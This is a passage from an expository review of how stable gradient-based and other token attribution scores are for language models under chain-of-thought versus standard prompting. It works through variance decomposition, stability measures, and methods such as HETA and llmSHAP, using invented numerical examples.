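Researchers could start by grouping existing runs by answer and reporting the within-answer and between-answer spread separately. This requires no new computation, but it doesn't fully separate the two causes. Runs that answer "yes" usually contain different reasoning from runs that answer "no", so the between-answer spread includes some of the effect of the reasoning.

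*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to prompt changes, shows that the law of total variance matches a "nested" analysis of variance, in which each changed version of a question belongs to only one question. Sampled runs have a similar structure, since a long reasoning text tends to occur with only one answer. To know whether the text or the answer changed the score, one also needs the score for the same text with the other answer.

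Fixing the answer token removes this ambiguity. Researchers could choose "no" and compute its score in every run, since "no" has a logit even when the model wrote "yes". Any remaining variation must then come from the reasoning.

The *Inseq* library (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) already lets the user supply the output text and attributes that text without generating a new one. *DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for reasoning models, also works on a stored response. It masks prompt tokens and measures how the probability of a fixed part of the response changes.

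A fixed target and foil would also fill a gap in the mathematics results, where Wu and colleagues computed no contrastive scores for correct answers. In the lemon problem, every run could get a score for "300" against "30", whatever the model answered.

The most complete remedy is a crossed design, which pairs every generated prefix with every answer of interest. The next table takes one reasoning text from each kind of run in the invented chain-of-thought example and gives the scores for "yes" and "no" after each text in two possible situations.

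| Reasoning text | Answer the model wrote | Scores for "yes" and "no" if the answer has no effect | Scores for "yes" and "no" if it has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| B | Yes | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| C | No | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| D | No | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

The scores for the answers that the model wrote are 1, 2, 0 and 1 in both situations, so grouping by answer gives a variance of 0.25 within answers and 0.25 between them in both. The situations differ only in the scores for the answers that the model did not write. The reasoning accounts for the whole variance of 0.5 if the answer has no effect, while the reasoning and the answer account for 0.25 each if it does.

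In general, the scores in such a grid have the form

$$S(c,a)=\mu+\alpha_c+\beta_a+\gamma_{ca}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_c$ is the effect of the reasoning text, and $\beta_a$ is the effect of the answer. The interaction $\gamma_{ca}$ captures how the effect of changing the answer depends on the reasoning text. It is zero in the table.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a similar statistical model for measurements made with language models. It treats prompt wordings as a random sample and the choice of language model as fixed. Averaging over more wordings reduces the random part, but only trying other language models shows how much that choice matters. In the crossed design, the reasoning texts are the random sample and the answers are chosen. Scoring 100 texts instead of 20 would estimate the effect of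 reasoning more precisely, but it would not measure the effect of answers left out of the grid.

Each cell needs only one score, because the text and the target are both fixed and only rounding error can change the score. For contrastive scores on a two-answer question, the second column is unnecessary because it would repeat the gradient norm or flip the sign of gradient × input. Researchers can therefore compute "yes" minus "no" in every run.

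More sampling would rarely fill the missing cells, because a model that has finished reasoning its way to "no" will seldom answer "yes". *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut off models' reasoning at several points, added a sentence telling the model to conclude, and sampled eight continuations from each point. The answers varied less as the reasoning went on, and by the end they varied little, whether right or wrong.

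*Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a related technique called forced answering. It inserts the start of an answer field after part of the reasoning and lets the model write a single token. The model has to answer at that point, but it still generates the answer itself, whereas a crossed design also fixes the answer.

Sarti and colleagues warn that forced text has limitations when it differs greatly from what the model would naturally write. The problem is smaller for a single answer token, because the gradient starts from that token's logit and the token never enters the input. With a longer answer, though, the model must read the forced beginning before the later tokens can be scored. Even with a single token, a score for "yes" after reasoning that led to "no" explains the logit of an answer the model was unlikely to give.

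When the answer and the lead-in are both fixed, standard prompting has zero spread on every saliency score and every question set, so chain-of-thought prompting can't be more stable. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by varying the lead-in under standard prompting, for example between "The answer is" and "So it must be". They could also compare how much a token's score varies across reasoning texts with how much scores differ between tokens. If "flips" scored between 1.0 and 1.2 after 20 different reasoning texts while "Dana" stayed below 0.1, the choice of text would hardly affect which of the two words appeared to matter.

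## Score size, model confidence and the choice of stability measure

Chain-of-thought prompting made the scores in the 2023 experiment smaller as well as closer together, and the first effect can produce the second. Multiplying every score by a number $c$ also multiplies their standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

$$\operatorname{SD}(cS)=|c|\operatorname{SD}(S)$$

If all the scores shrank to a tenth of their size, the clusters in a plot would be ten times tighter even if the scores kept exactly the same proportions. The coefficient of variation corrects for this by dividing the standard deviation by the size of the mean, so that $c$ cancels. The two measures disagree about the invented "yes" and "no" runs from the previous section:

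| Prompting style | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With reasoning, the standard deviation of the scores falls by almost two-thirds, but the coefficient of variation rises because the mean falls even further, to a quarter of its old value. If every score had simply shrunk by that factor, the standard deviation would be 0.5, but it is 0.71. The drop in score size therefore more than explains the smaller spread, and the scores became less stable relative to their size.

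Wu and colleagues don't make this correction. When they tested score size on GPT-Neo and GPT-2 XL, the relevant tokens' scores had smaller magnitudes and variances with reasoning. They took the smaller variances as a sign that the models were more "stable", but one would expect the variances to fall if the magnitudes did.

The absolute spread is still informative because gradient × input is in the same units as the logit, so a score that moves by 0.1 makes less difference to the answer than one that moves by 2. If the question has less direct influence after a long piece of reasoning, changes in that influence matter less too. But this is a claim about how much the question matters, whereas "more stable" suggests that the model uses the question more consistently.

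### Why the scores might shrink

Wu and colleagues suggest that the model has to spread its attention over more tokens. Attention lets one position in the text draw on others, using weights that add up to 1. If the weights were equal across $n$ tokens, each would be $1/n$, and the gradient flowing through them to any one token would shrink as the text grew.

The worked examples account for much of the extra text. Adding an explanation lengthens the first example from 23 words to 62 in the CoinFlip prompts, but only from 25 to 34 in the SST prompts. If all tokens had equal weight, by these counts each would keep 37% of its earlier weight on CoinFlip and 74% on SST, so if length dilutes the scores, they should drop more on CoinFlip. For the two smaller models, Wu and colleagues describe the drop in size and variance as clearest on CoinFlip and GSM8K. This fits the hypothesis, though the question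 sets also differ in difficulty and in the kind of answer.

Dilution isn't inevitable, however. Plain gradients don't have to add up to a fixed total. If a model simply summed a contribution from each token, adding text wouldn't change the gradients of the existing tokens. Real attention weights also aren't equal, so a model can put nearly all the weight on "flips" even among hundreds of other words.

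The distance between the question and the answer is another possible cause. In standard prompting, the question ends just before "The answer is", while chain-of-thought prompting puts several sentences between the question and the answer. Plain gradient × input tends to favour the token just before the prediction, as in the "barking" example. Yin and Neubig found that the advantage of contrastive scores over plain ones tended to grow as the deciding word got further from the target. Plain scores may therefore shrink more than contrastive ones when reasoning separates the question from the answer, although both kinds shrank in Wu and colleagues' results.

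Two controls would help to separate these causes:

- **Match the prompt length.** Eight coin-flip examples with explanations are about as long as 22 with direct answers. If scores shrink just as much with 22 direct examples, the length of the prompt is enough to explain it.
- **Remove the generated reasoning.** Researchers could keep the examples with explanations but write "The answer is" straight after the new question. Any further drop when the model writes its own reasoning would come from that reasoning or from the greater distance.

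The worked examples are the same in all 20 runs, so their length can't make a score vary from run to run. But their length can reduce the variation that the generated text causes, and the two prompting styles use examples of different lengths.

### Confidence, logits and probabilities

A model's confidence can also shrink the scores, depending on which output someone differentiates. Suppose that "no" and "yes" share all the probability and have logits $z_{\text{no}}$ and $z_{\text{yes}}$. The probability of "no" is then

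$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{no}}-z_{\text{yes}})}}$$

and its gradient with respect to a token's embedding $x$ is

$$\nabla_x p=p(1-p)\,\nabla_x(z_{\text{no}}-z_{\text{yes}})$$

The last factor is the contrastive gradient from the background section. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 when $p=0.99$, so the same contrastive gradient gives a score about 25 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$. This effect is called saturation, because changes in the logits barely move a probability that is already close to 1.

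In an invented example, the contrastive gradient × input of "flips" is 0.5 in one run and 1.5 in another. If the model is undecided in both runs, the scores based on probability are 0.125 and 0.375. If it is 99% sure in both, they are about 0.005 and 0.015, which look almost identical in a plot even though the second is three times the first. Reasoning often settles the answer before the model reaches the answer token, so someone who differentiated probabilities could easily mistake the model's confidence for stability in the explanation.

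Differentiating the logarithm of the probability causes a different problem. With two answers, the factor for the model's answer is one minus that answer's probability. If "no" has a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.1 in runs that answer "no" and 0.9 in runs that answer "yes". Under standard prompting, where the text before the answer is the same in every run, the unlikely answer would get scores nine times as large as the likely one.

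A logit has neither factor, so it matters which quantity Wu and colleagues used. They describe the output as "the logit for the predicted next token", but their formulas refer only to the model's prediction. They took the formulas from Yin and Neubig, who also refer to the model output in general terms and give the logit as an example.

*TDD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reuses Yin and Neubig's code to compare attribution methods, with some changes to support more models. In this version, the plain scores come from the gradient of the target's logit, and the contrastive scores come from the gradient of the target's logit minus the foil's. Only the erasure score uses probabilities. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they ran the same code, but they probably used logits too. If so, saturation of the final softmax doesn't explain why their scores shrank.

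Confidence could still affect the scores indirectly. Attention weights come from softmax functions inside the model, which also saturate. When a weight is close to 1, small changes in the input hardly alter it, so less of the gradient flows through the softmax.

Unlike the gradient of a probability, the gradient of a single logit can also change when the same amount is added to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the coin-flip example, the gradients at "flips" were $(0.5,\,0.8)$ for "no" and $(-0.1,\,0.6)$ for "yes". If different reasoning adds $(1,\,0)$ to both, the plain L1 norm for "no" rises from 1.3 to 2.3, while the contrastive gradient stays at $(0.6,\,0.2)$, with a norm of 0.8. Part of the spread in a plain score may therefore be unrelated to the choice between the answers.

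Other software makes different choices. The documentation of for-sight-ai's *Saliency* gives both a class logit and a token probability as examples of the output to differentiate. The gradient explainer in ferret, another library for explaining models, uses logits. Two studies that both report "gradient saliency" can therefore reach different conclusions about stability because they differentiated different outputs.

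### A theorem about longer reasoning

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers what looks like a theoretical reason for stability. It examines how much a change in the question can alter the result of step-by-step reasoning, and concludes that more steps reduce the effect but never remove it.

They treat reasoning as one function applied again and again. The state after step $k$ is $h_k=f(h_{k-1},x)$, where $x$ stands for the question and the starting state is zero. They assume that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of its inputs:

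$$\lVert f(h,x)-f(h',x')\rVert\le\gamma\lVert h-h'\rVert+C\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If someone changes the question by $\delta$, the resulting change $\varepsilon_K$ in the state after $K$ steps satisfies

$$\lVert\varepsilon_K\rVert\le\Big(A\gamma^K+\frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma^K)\Big)\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Here $A$ is the largest ratio of the change after the first step to the change in the question. With $\gamma<1$, each step damps the error from the previous state, but the altered question also enters the computation again at each step. As $K$ grows, the bracket approaches the nonzero value $C/(1-\gamma)$, which supports the conclusion that the bound never vanishes, however long the reasoning.

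The other conclusion, that more steps lower the bound, doesn't follow from these definitions. Rearranging the bracket gives

$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}+\Big(A-\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\Big)\gamma^K$$

The bracket falls with $K$ only if $A$ is larger than $C/(1-\gamma)$. But the first state is $f(0,x)$, so the Lipschitz assumption limits $A$ to at most $C$, which is smaller than $C/(1-\gamma)$ when $0<\gamma<1$. The bound therefore gets looser as the reasoning gets longer. With $C=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $A=1$, the bracket is 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, and approaches 2 as $K$ grows.

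The experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters many differently worded prompts for the same questions and measured how much the answers varied. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 when every prompt leads to the same answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was 0.475 for Llama2-7b and 0.097 for Qwen3-8b, a much newer model that writes long reasoning. When they told the models to use between 1 and 16 steps, the answers varied less with more steps, until the improvement levelled off.

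This matters for saliency scores mainly through its effect on the answers. If longer reasoning leads a model to the same answer more often, the spread in scores between answers may fall. But Wang and colleagues varied the prompt, while Wu and colleagues kept it fixed and let the sampling vary. When the question does not change, $\delta$ is zero and there is no prompt-induced change for the theorem to limit.

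A bound of this kind also restricts only the size of the gradient. If small changes in $x$ can move the output only a little, the gradient must be small, but it can still vary within that limit. For example, $\sin(100x)/100$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope, $\cos(100x)$, varies between −1 and 1. To show that gradients are stable, a theorem would have to limit how fast the gradient changes.

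Finally, the theorem lets the altered question affect every reasoning step, whereas Wu and colleagues' scores measure only direct influence. Even a correct proof that longer reasoning dampens the effect of changes to the question would therefore be about a different quantity from the one they measured.

### Comparing the measures on one example

A stability measure can include or leave out other things besides scale. In this invented example, each prompting style has one run that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and four question tokens have positive scores.

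| Token | Standard, "yes" run | Standard, "no" run | Chain-of-thought, "yes" run | Chain-of-thought, "no" run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flips" | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "not" | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "heads" | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Dana" | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Under standard prompting, every score halves but the proportions stay the same. With reasoning, the scores change little in absolute terms, but "flips" and "not" swap ranks, and so do "heads" and "Dana". The next table shows five stability measures for these scores. In the formulas, $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $\sigma_i$ and $\bar s_i$ are the standard deviation and mean of that score over the runs, $d_i$ is the difference between the token's ranks in the two runs, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $T_k$ and $T_k'$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in each run.

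| Measure | Formula | Standard | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of "flips" | $\sigma_i$ | 2 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient of variation of "flips" | $\sigma_i/\lvert\bar s_i\rvert$ | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation of the normalised score of "flips" | SD of $s_i/\sum_j\lvert s_j\rvert$ | 0 | 0.05 |
| Spearman rank correlation | $1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| Top-1 overlap | $\lvert T_1\cap T_1'\rvert/1$ | 1 | 0 |
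| Top-2 overlap | $\lvert T_2\cap T_2'\rvert/2$ | 1 | 1 |

Chain-of-thought prompting is more stable than standard prompting when measured by the standard deviation or the coefficient of variation, but less stable when measured by the normalised score, the rank correlation or top-1 overlap. Top-2 overlap does not distinguish between the two methods.

The standard deviation doesn't show whether the scores are close together because they are small. It is also unreliable for comparing models, since typical gradient size depends on how large a model's embeddings are.

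The coefficient of variation removes the scale, but it can become very large or undefined for scores that take both signs. If "flips" scores 1.0 in one run and −0.9 in the other, the mean is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.95 and the coefficient of variation is 19. If the second score is −1.0, the mean is zero and the coefficient is undefined. Means at or near zero will be common with contrastive gradient × input on yes/no questions, because the score changes sign with the answer. Taking absolute values first avoids the problem but hides the change of sign. The coefficient of variation suits L1 norms better because they are never negative, though it can still exaggerate tiny changes in tokens that barely matter.

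Normalising turns each score into a share of the total. It is optional and off by default in the code that Feng and colleagues reuse, and Wu and colleagues' formulas don't include it. The result depends on which tokens count towards the total. Suppose "flips" scores 1 in two runs, but the scores of all the other tokens add up to 9 in the first and 19 in the second because the reasoning is longer. The word's share drops from 10% to 5%. Counting only the question tokens prevents this, but it hides any shift of influence from the whole question to the reasoning.

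Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the tokens and ignores the size of the scores, so a swap between two nearly equal scores counts the same as a swap between very different ones. In a long question, it may mostly measure the order of dozens of unimportant words. If the scores are signed and a changed answer reverses every sign, the correlation is −1 even though each token's influence has the same size as before.

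Top-k overlap focuses on the important tokens, but the result depends on $k$. In the chain-of-thought example, the overlap is 0 for the top token, 1 for the top two and 0.67 for the top three. Some overlap also happens by chance. If a question had seven relevant tokens, two random selections of five would share 71% of their tokens on average.

Rank correlation and top-k overlap compare two runs at a time, and 20 runs make 190 pairs. Runs with identical text agree perfectly. In the earlier case of four outputs that occur 14, 3, 2 and 1 times, half of the 190 pairs have identical text. An average over all pairs would look high even if the four outputs gave quite different scores, so researchers should also report the average over pairs with different text.

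### Dividing by the change in output

The measures so far ignore how much the model's output changed. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes several relative measures, including relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output logits. For an input $x$, a slightly altered input $x'$, explanations $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$, and logits $h(x)$ and $h(x')$, it is

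$$\max_{x'}\frac{\Big\lVert\dfrac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\Big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon\big)}$$

The division in the numerator is done token by token, and $\epsilon$, a small number, prevents division by zero. A higher value means a less stable explanation. The measure uses percentage changes so that people can compare attribution methods whose scores differ greatly in size.

Percentage changes give heavy weight to unimportant tokens. In the chain-of-thought example, going from the "yes" run to the "no" run changes "flips" by 25% and "Dana" by 100%. "Dana" has the lowest score in the first run, but it contributes about 70% of the squared total. Percentage changes also depend on the choice of reference, so the standard scores fall by 50% in one direction and rise by 100% in the other.

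Most stability measures, including this one, were designed for small changes to the input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews several such definitions, including how similar the explanations are for similar inputs. Repeated sampling leaves the question unchanged. Relative input stability divides by the change in the input, which is zero if the question is the input.

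Relative output stability is also poorly suited to sampled answers. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which tests explanations of models that recognise human movements, applies the measure only when both inputs lead to the same prediction. For sampled answers, that rule would exclude every pair of runs with different answers. Under standard prompting with a fixed lead-in, the remaining pairs have identical text and scores, so the measure is always zero, which indicates perfect stability.

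Dropping the rule makes the problem worse. A "yes" run and a "no" run with the same lead-in have identical logits before the answer token and differ only in which token the model sampled. The explanation changes with the target, but the output change is zero, so the ratio depends entirely on the arbitrary value of $\epsilon$.

With chain-of-thought prompting, the logits do change from run to run, but the ratio can hide large changes in the explanation. If the explanation changes by the same percentage in two pairs of runs but the logits move four times as far in the second pair, the second ratio is a quarter of the first. This scaling makes sense if the explanation should change along with the output, but the ratio doesn't show whether a reader would see the same words highlighted each time.

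*From Movements to Metrics* describes the output change in terms of the predicted probability. If the gap between the "no" and "yes" logits grows from 4.6 to 6.6, the probability of "no" only rises from 0.990 to 0.999. The output change is 2 in logits but less than 0.01 in probability, so using probabilities makes a confident model's explanations look far less stable.

Two of the simpler measures would resolve most of the doubt about scale in the GSM8K result. The coefficient of variation of the L1 norms would show whether the spread of the scores fell proportionally more than their average size, and the rank correlation of the question tokens would show whether the same words still ranked highest.

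## Other attribution methods under repeated sampling

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an embedding. If the logit is flat around the embedding of "flips", the word scores zero in every run. The score then looks perfectly stable, even if replacing the word would change the answer. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to fix this weakness by combining three signals:

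$$\text{Attr}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ measures attention flow. It traces attention from the target position back through the model's layers and gives each input token a share of the total, so the shares add up to 1. $S_i$ measures curvature, or how fast the gradient itself changes. It comes from the second derivatives of the target's log-probability, which together form a table called the Hessian. $I_i$ measures what happens when the method masks the token. If $p$ is the model's original distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the distribution after masking, then

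$$I_i=\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when masking changes nothing. If the model gives "no" a probability of 90% and "yes" 10%, and masking the word "flips" makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.37. Pramanik and colleagues set both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5.

Masking probably handles the problem of flat regions better than curvature does. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that stays at zero until $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 2. At the origin, its gradient and second derivatives are all zero. Masking takes a larger step, so it can reveal effects that first and second derivatives miss.

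Some of HETA's stability comes from its definition. In the published algorithm, the model receives only the text before the target, so the attention flow and the masking term don't depend on which answer the model samples. Under standard prompting with a fixed lead-in, these two terms are the same in "yes" and "no" runs, and only the curvature term can differ. The attention shares also add up to 1 however long the text is, so the average share per token is diluted as the text gets longer.

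The curvature term depends on the model's confidence too. For a question with two answers, let $p$ be the probability of "no" and $d$ the "no" logit minus the "yes" logit. Then

$$\nabla^2\log p=(1-p)\,\nabla^2 d-p(1-p)\,\nabla d\,\nabla d^{\top}$$

Both factors approach zero as $p$ approaches 1, so this term can saturate like the gradient of a probability.

The full Hessian is too large to compute, so HETA estimates the curvature using random vectors of +1s and −1s. Its scores can therefore vary even on a fixed text, unless each run uses the same random seed.

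### What the HETA decoding test measured

Pramanik and colleagues varied the temperature, top-k sampling, top-p sampling and the repetition penalty. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and the repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. They used 54 combinations of settings, each with three random seeds.

For each attribution method, they recorded the largest relative change in three quality metrics. Two of these, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, perturb the input according to the attribution scores and measure how the model's output distribution shifts. The third, dependent sentence attribution (DSA), uses 2,000 texts that join an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer. The DSA score is the total attribution on the tokens needed for the answer minus the attribution on the story.

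The table compares HETA with integrated gradients, giving the changes in Soft-NC, Soft-NS and DSA in that order.

| Model | HETA | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 0.8%, 0.9%, 0.7% | 3.2%, 3.4%, 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1 (70 billion) | 0.6%, 0.8%, 0.6% | 2.7%, 3.0%, 2.3% |
| Phi-3 (14 billion) | 0.9%, 0.9%, 0.8% | 3.5%, 4.0%, 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 0.9%, 0.9%, 0.8% | 4.0%, 4.6%, 3.3% |

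These percentages describe average quality, not the scores of individual tokens. Suppose two tokens contain the evidence for an answer. In one run they receive 50% and 10% of the attribution, and in the next they receive 10% and 50%. If the story receives 20% each time, DSA is 0.4 in both runs, even though each token's score changed by a factor of five.

Averaging over many texts hides even more variation. If the DSA of each text varied independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 2,000 texts would have a standard deviation of only 0.007. A steady average is useful for comparing attribution methods on a benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the same words would be highlighted if the model answered the question again.

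The DSA test also leaves out reasoning. The input is the passage and the question, and the target is the first token of the model's answer. Changing the decoding settings can change that token but not the text before it, so this part of the test resembles standard prompting.

Relative changes can also make a metric with a high average look steadier. On LongRA, which tests long-distance connections between words, Llama's Soft-NC is 9.9 for HETA and 0.13 for integrated gradients. If the percentages in the table apply to these values, Soft-NC moved by about 0.06 for HETA and 0.004 for integrated gradients. HETA's change is smaller as a percentage but about 17 times larger in absolute terms.

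The DSA values are also hard to interpret because Pramanik and colleagues don't explain their scale. The attribution shares add up to 1, so DSA can't exceed 1, yet they report values as high as 5.10.

The HETA paper attributes the method's steadier metrics to its three components. A smaller decoding test gives some support for this. Averaged over the four models, the metrics changed by 0.8% with the full method, 1.6% without curvature, 1.8% without masking and 2.1% without attention flow.

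### Individual token scores in HETA

In a separate experiment, Pramanik and colleagues measured the spread of individual scores. They added random noise to the embeddings, computed the standard deviation of each token's score and averaged over the tokens. The average was 0.025 for the full HETA method, 0.022 for masking alone and 0.087 for curvature alone. The same calculation on sampled outputs would quantify the spread in Wu and colleagues' plots. But the noise in this experiment was in the input, and the versions of HETA may produce scores on different scales, which would distort the comparison.

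Pramanik and colleagues got a clearer result from rewording when they changed sentences between active and passive voice and compared the order of the matching tokens' scores. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the full method and 0.54 for curvature alone. Unlike the spread in Wu and colleagues' rewording plots, a rank correlation doesn't improve just because the scores get smaller.

HETA's rankings also matched the effects of direct interventions better than gradient rankings did. In GPT-J, the model used for most of the 2023 results, Pramanik and colleagues replaced individual tokens' contributions inside the model with contributions from another run and measured how far the target's log-probability fell. The rank correlation with this drop was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for token gradients. This is a reason to doubt that a stable gradient score identifies the words that matter most, though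 the test did not use chain-of-thought answers.

### Shapley values and random outputs

Methods that remove parts of the prompt and generate new outputs have a different problem. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total payoff among the players who produced it. In a prompt, the players are features such as words, sentences or symptoms. The payoff $h(S)$ is a number computed from the model's output when the prompt contains only the features in $S$.

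A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it to every possible subset of the others. With two features, the values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[h(\{1\})-h(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[h(\{1,2\})-h(\{2\})\big]$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[h(\{2\})-h(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[h(\{1,2\})-h(\{1\})\big]$$

If each payoff is a fixed number, $h(\{1\})$ and $h(\{2\})$ cancel in the sum of the scores, leaving $h(\{1,2\})-h(\varnothing)$. The scores therefore sum to the total effect of the features, a property called efficiency.

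Random sampling breaks this rule. Suppose the prompt with only the first feature gives a payoff of 0.7 when the program computes $\phi_1$ and 0.5 when it computes $\phi_2$. The terms no longer cancel, leaving 0.1. Naudot and colleagues show that the rule holds again if the program generates one output per subset, caches it and reuses it for every feature.

Caching makes the scores add up, but it doesn't make them less random. In this example, neither feature has any effect and each of the four payoffs has an independent standard deviation of 0.2. Each payoff enters $\phi_1$ with a weight of $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, so the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

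$$\sqrt{4\times\tfrac14\times0.2^2}=0.2$$

A single calculation could easily give a useless feature a score of 0.2 or −0.2. Caching doesn't change this, because each subset appears only once in the formula for a given feature. Recomputing the scores from the same cache would give identical values every time, but a new cache would give different ones. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random than it is.

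Averaging several outputs per subset reduces the noise. With 16 draws, the standard deviations of each payoff and of the score fall from 0.2 to 0.05. The scores still won't add up exactly unless the program uses the same averages for every feature.

In this example the prompt and the features stay the same, and the scores vary only because the model generated different outputs, so all the variation is sampling noise. The gradient of a fixed text has no noise apart from rounding error, so more runs would give a more precise estimate of the spread of a saliency score but wouldn't reduce it. A standard deviation of 0.2 therefore means something different for each method, and ranking the methods by standard deviation alone would be misleading.

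### The llmSHAP experiments

Naudot and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, and each symptom was a feature. They generated a base answer from the full list and further answers from subsets of the symptoms. They then used a separate model to measure how similar each further answer was in meaning to the base answer, and took that similarity as the payoff.

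The base answer has a role similar to the target's in a saliency score. If the base answer is influenza in one run and pneumonia in the next, the payoffs measure similarity to different answers, so the symptoms' scores can change even if every other output stays the same.

One study compared Shapley values computed from fresh outputs with three methods that require less computation. The first method cached the outputs, the second removed one symptom at a time from the full list, and the third considered subsets within a moving window of three symptoms. As the number of symptoms changed, the cached scores agreed most consistently with the Shapley values, followed by the moving-window scores and then the scores from removing one symptom at a time.

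"Stable" in this experiment means that agreement stayed similar for short and long lists of symptoms. Naudot and colleagues don't report how much a symptom's score varied when they repeated the calculation. Their reference scores also came from random outputs, so even a second set of Shapley values computed the same way might not match them exactly.

Noise may also have contributed to the poor result for removing one symptom at a time. Each score from that method is the difference between two payoffs, so its standard deviation in the earlier example would be 0.28, compared with 0.2 for a Shapley value. The two methods also measure different effects, and the experiment can't separate the influence of that difference from the influence of noise.

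Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with every feature. Ten symptoms have 1,024 subsets, and the 21 words of the coin-flip question about Dana and Omar have more than two million. Averaging 16 outputs per subset would require 16 times as many outputs. Naudot and colleagues note that each output also takes more computation with reasoning models.

### Scoring a fixed response

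One way to avoid this noise is to measure the probability of a response that already exists. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by comparing the probability of a response $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when that token is unknown:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p\text{ without the value of token }i)}$$

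The denominator averages the response's probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each token by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. If a response has a probability of 0.8 with "flips" and 0.4 on average with the alternatives, the score is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The calculation requires no new outputs, so repeating it gives the same score.

In experiments with top-p sampling, Shilpika and colleagues prompted each model 500 times and scored the most frequent response. This is reasonable when one response dominates, but one rarely does with chain-of-thought outputs. On most of the mathematics questions in the 2023 experiment, nearly all of GPT-J's outputs were different, so scoring only the most frequent one would leave out most of what the model wrote.

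### Stable accuracy and stable attributions

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, used a related method on newer models from the Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-3 families. They generated a response with greedy decoding, removed one prompt word at a time and measured how much the average log-probability of that response changed. They then asked the model whether each influential word mattered. If the model answered no, they suppressed that word inside the model and generated a new response. With Qwen-3.5-4B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.3% to 81.2%.

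To check that this gain did not depend on greedy decoding, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five sampled runs on 300 questions. Average accuracy was 74.1% without suppression (standard deviation 1.0 percentage points) and 79.6% with it (standard deviation 2.3 points). Across the models and question sets, most standard deviations were two points or less.

This shows that accuracy was fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the attributions were, because Jiang and colleagues kept the same suppressed words in all five runs and didn't rescore the prompt words for each new response. They say that the test covers only the effect of decoding, not a repeat of the whole procedure.

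Accuracy is also a poor indicator of which words a method selected. On GSM8K, suppressing one, three or five words in Qwen-3.5-4B gave accuracies of 81.2%, 81.1% and 81.2%, so accuracy might have stayed the same if a new run had selected a different word. Conversely, a word can keep the same score in every run while the model's answers switch between right and wrong.

Another of their examples shows how greedy decoding can exaggerate a word's influence. The model's most probable next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Removing "and" from the earlier text reduced this to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most probable. Removing "and" therefore changes which word the model writes under greedy decoding. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, it only makes "complete" less frequent, and the model usually writes something else either way.

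### Repeating the 2023 comparison

HETA and llmSHAP use newer models than the 2023 experiment, but neither study compares the spread of token scores under chain-of-thought and standard prompting. The accuracy test by Jiang and colleagues doesn't either. These results therefore don't show whether Wu and colleagues' finding holds for larger models or models trained to reason.

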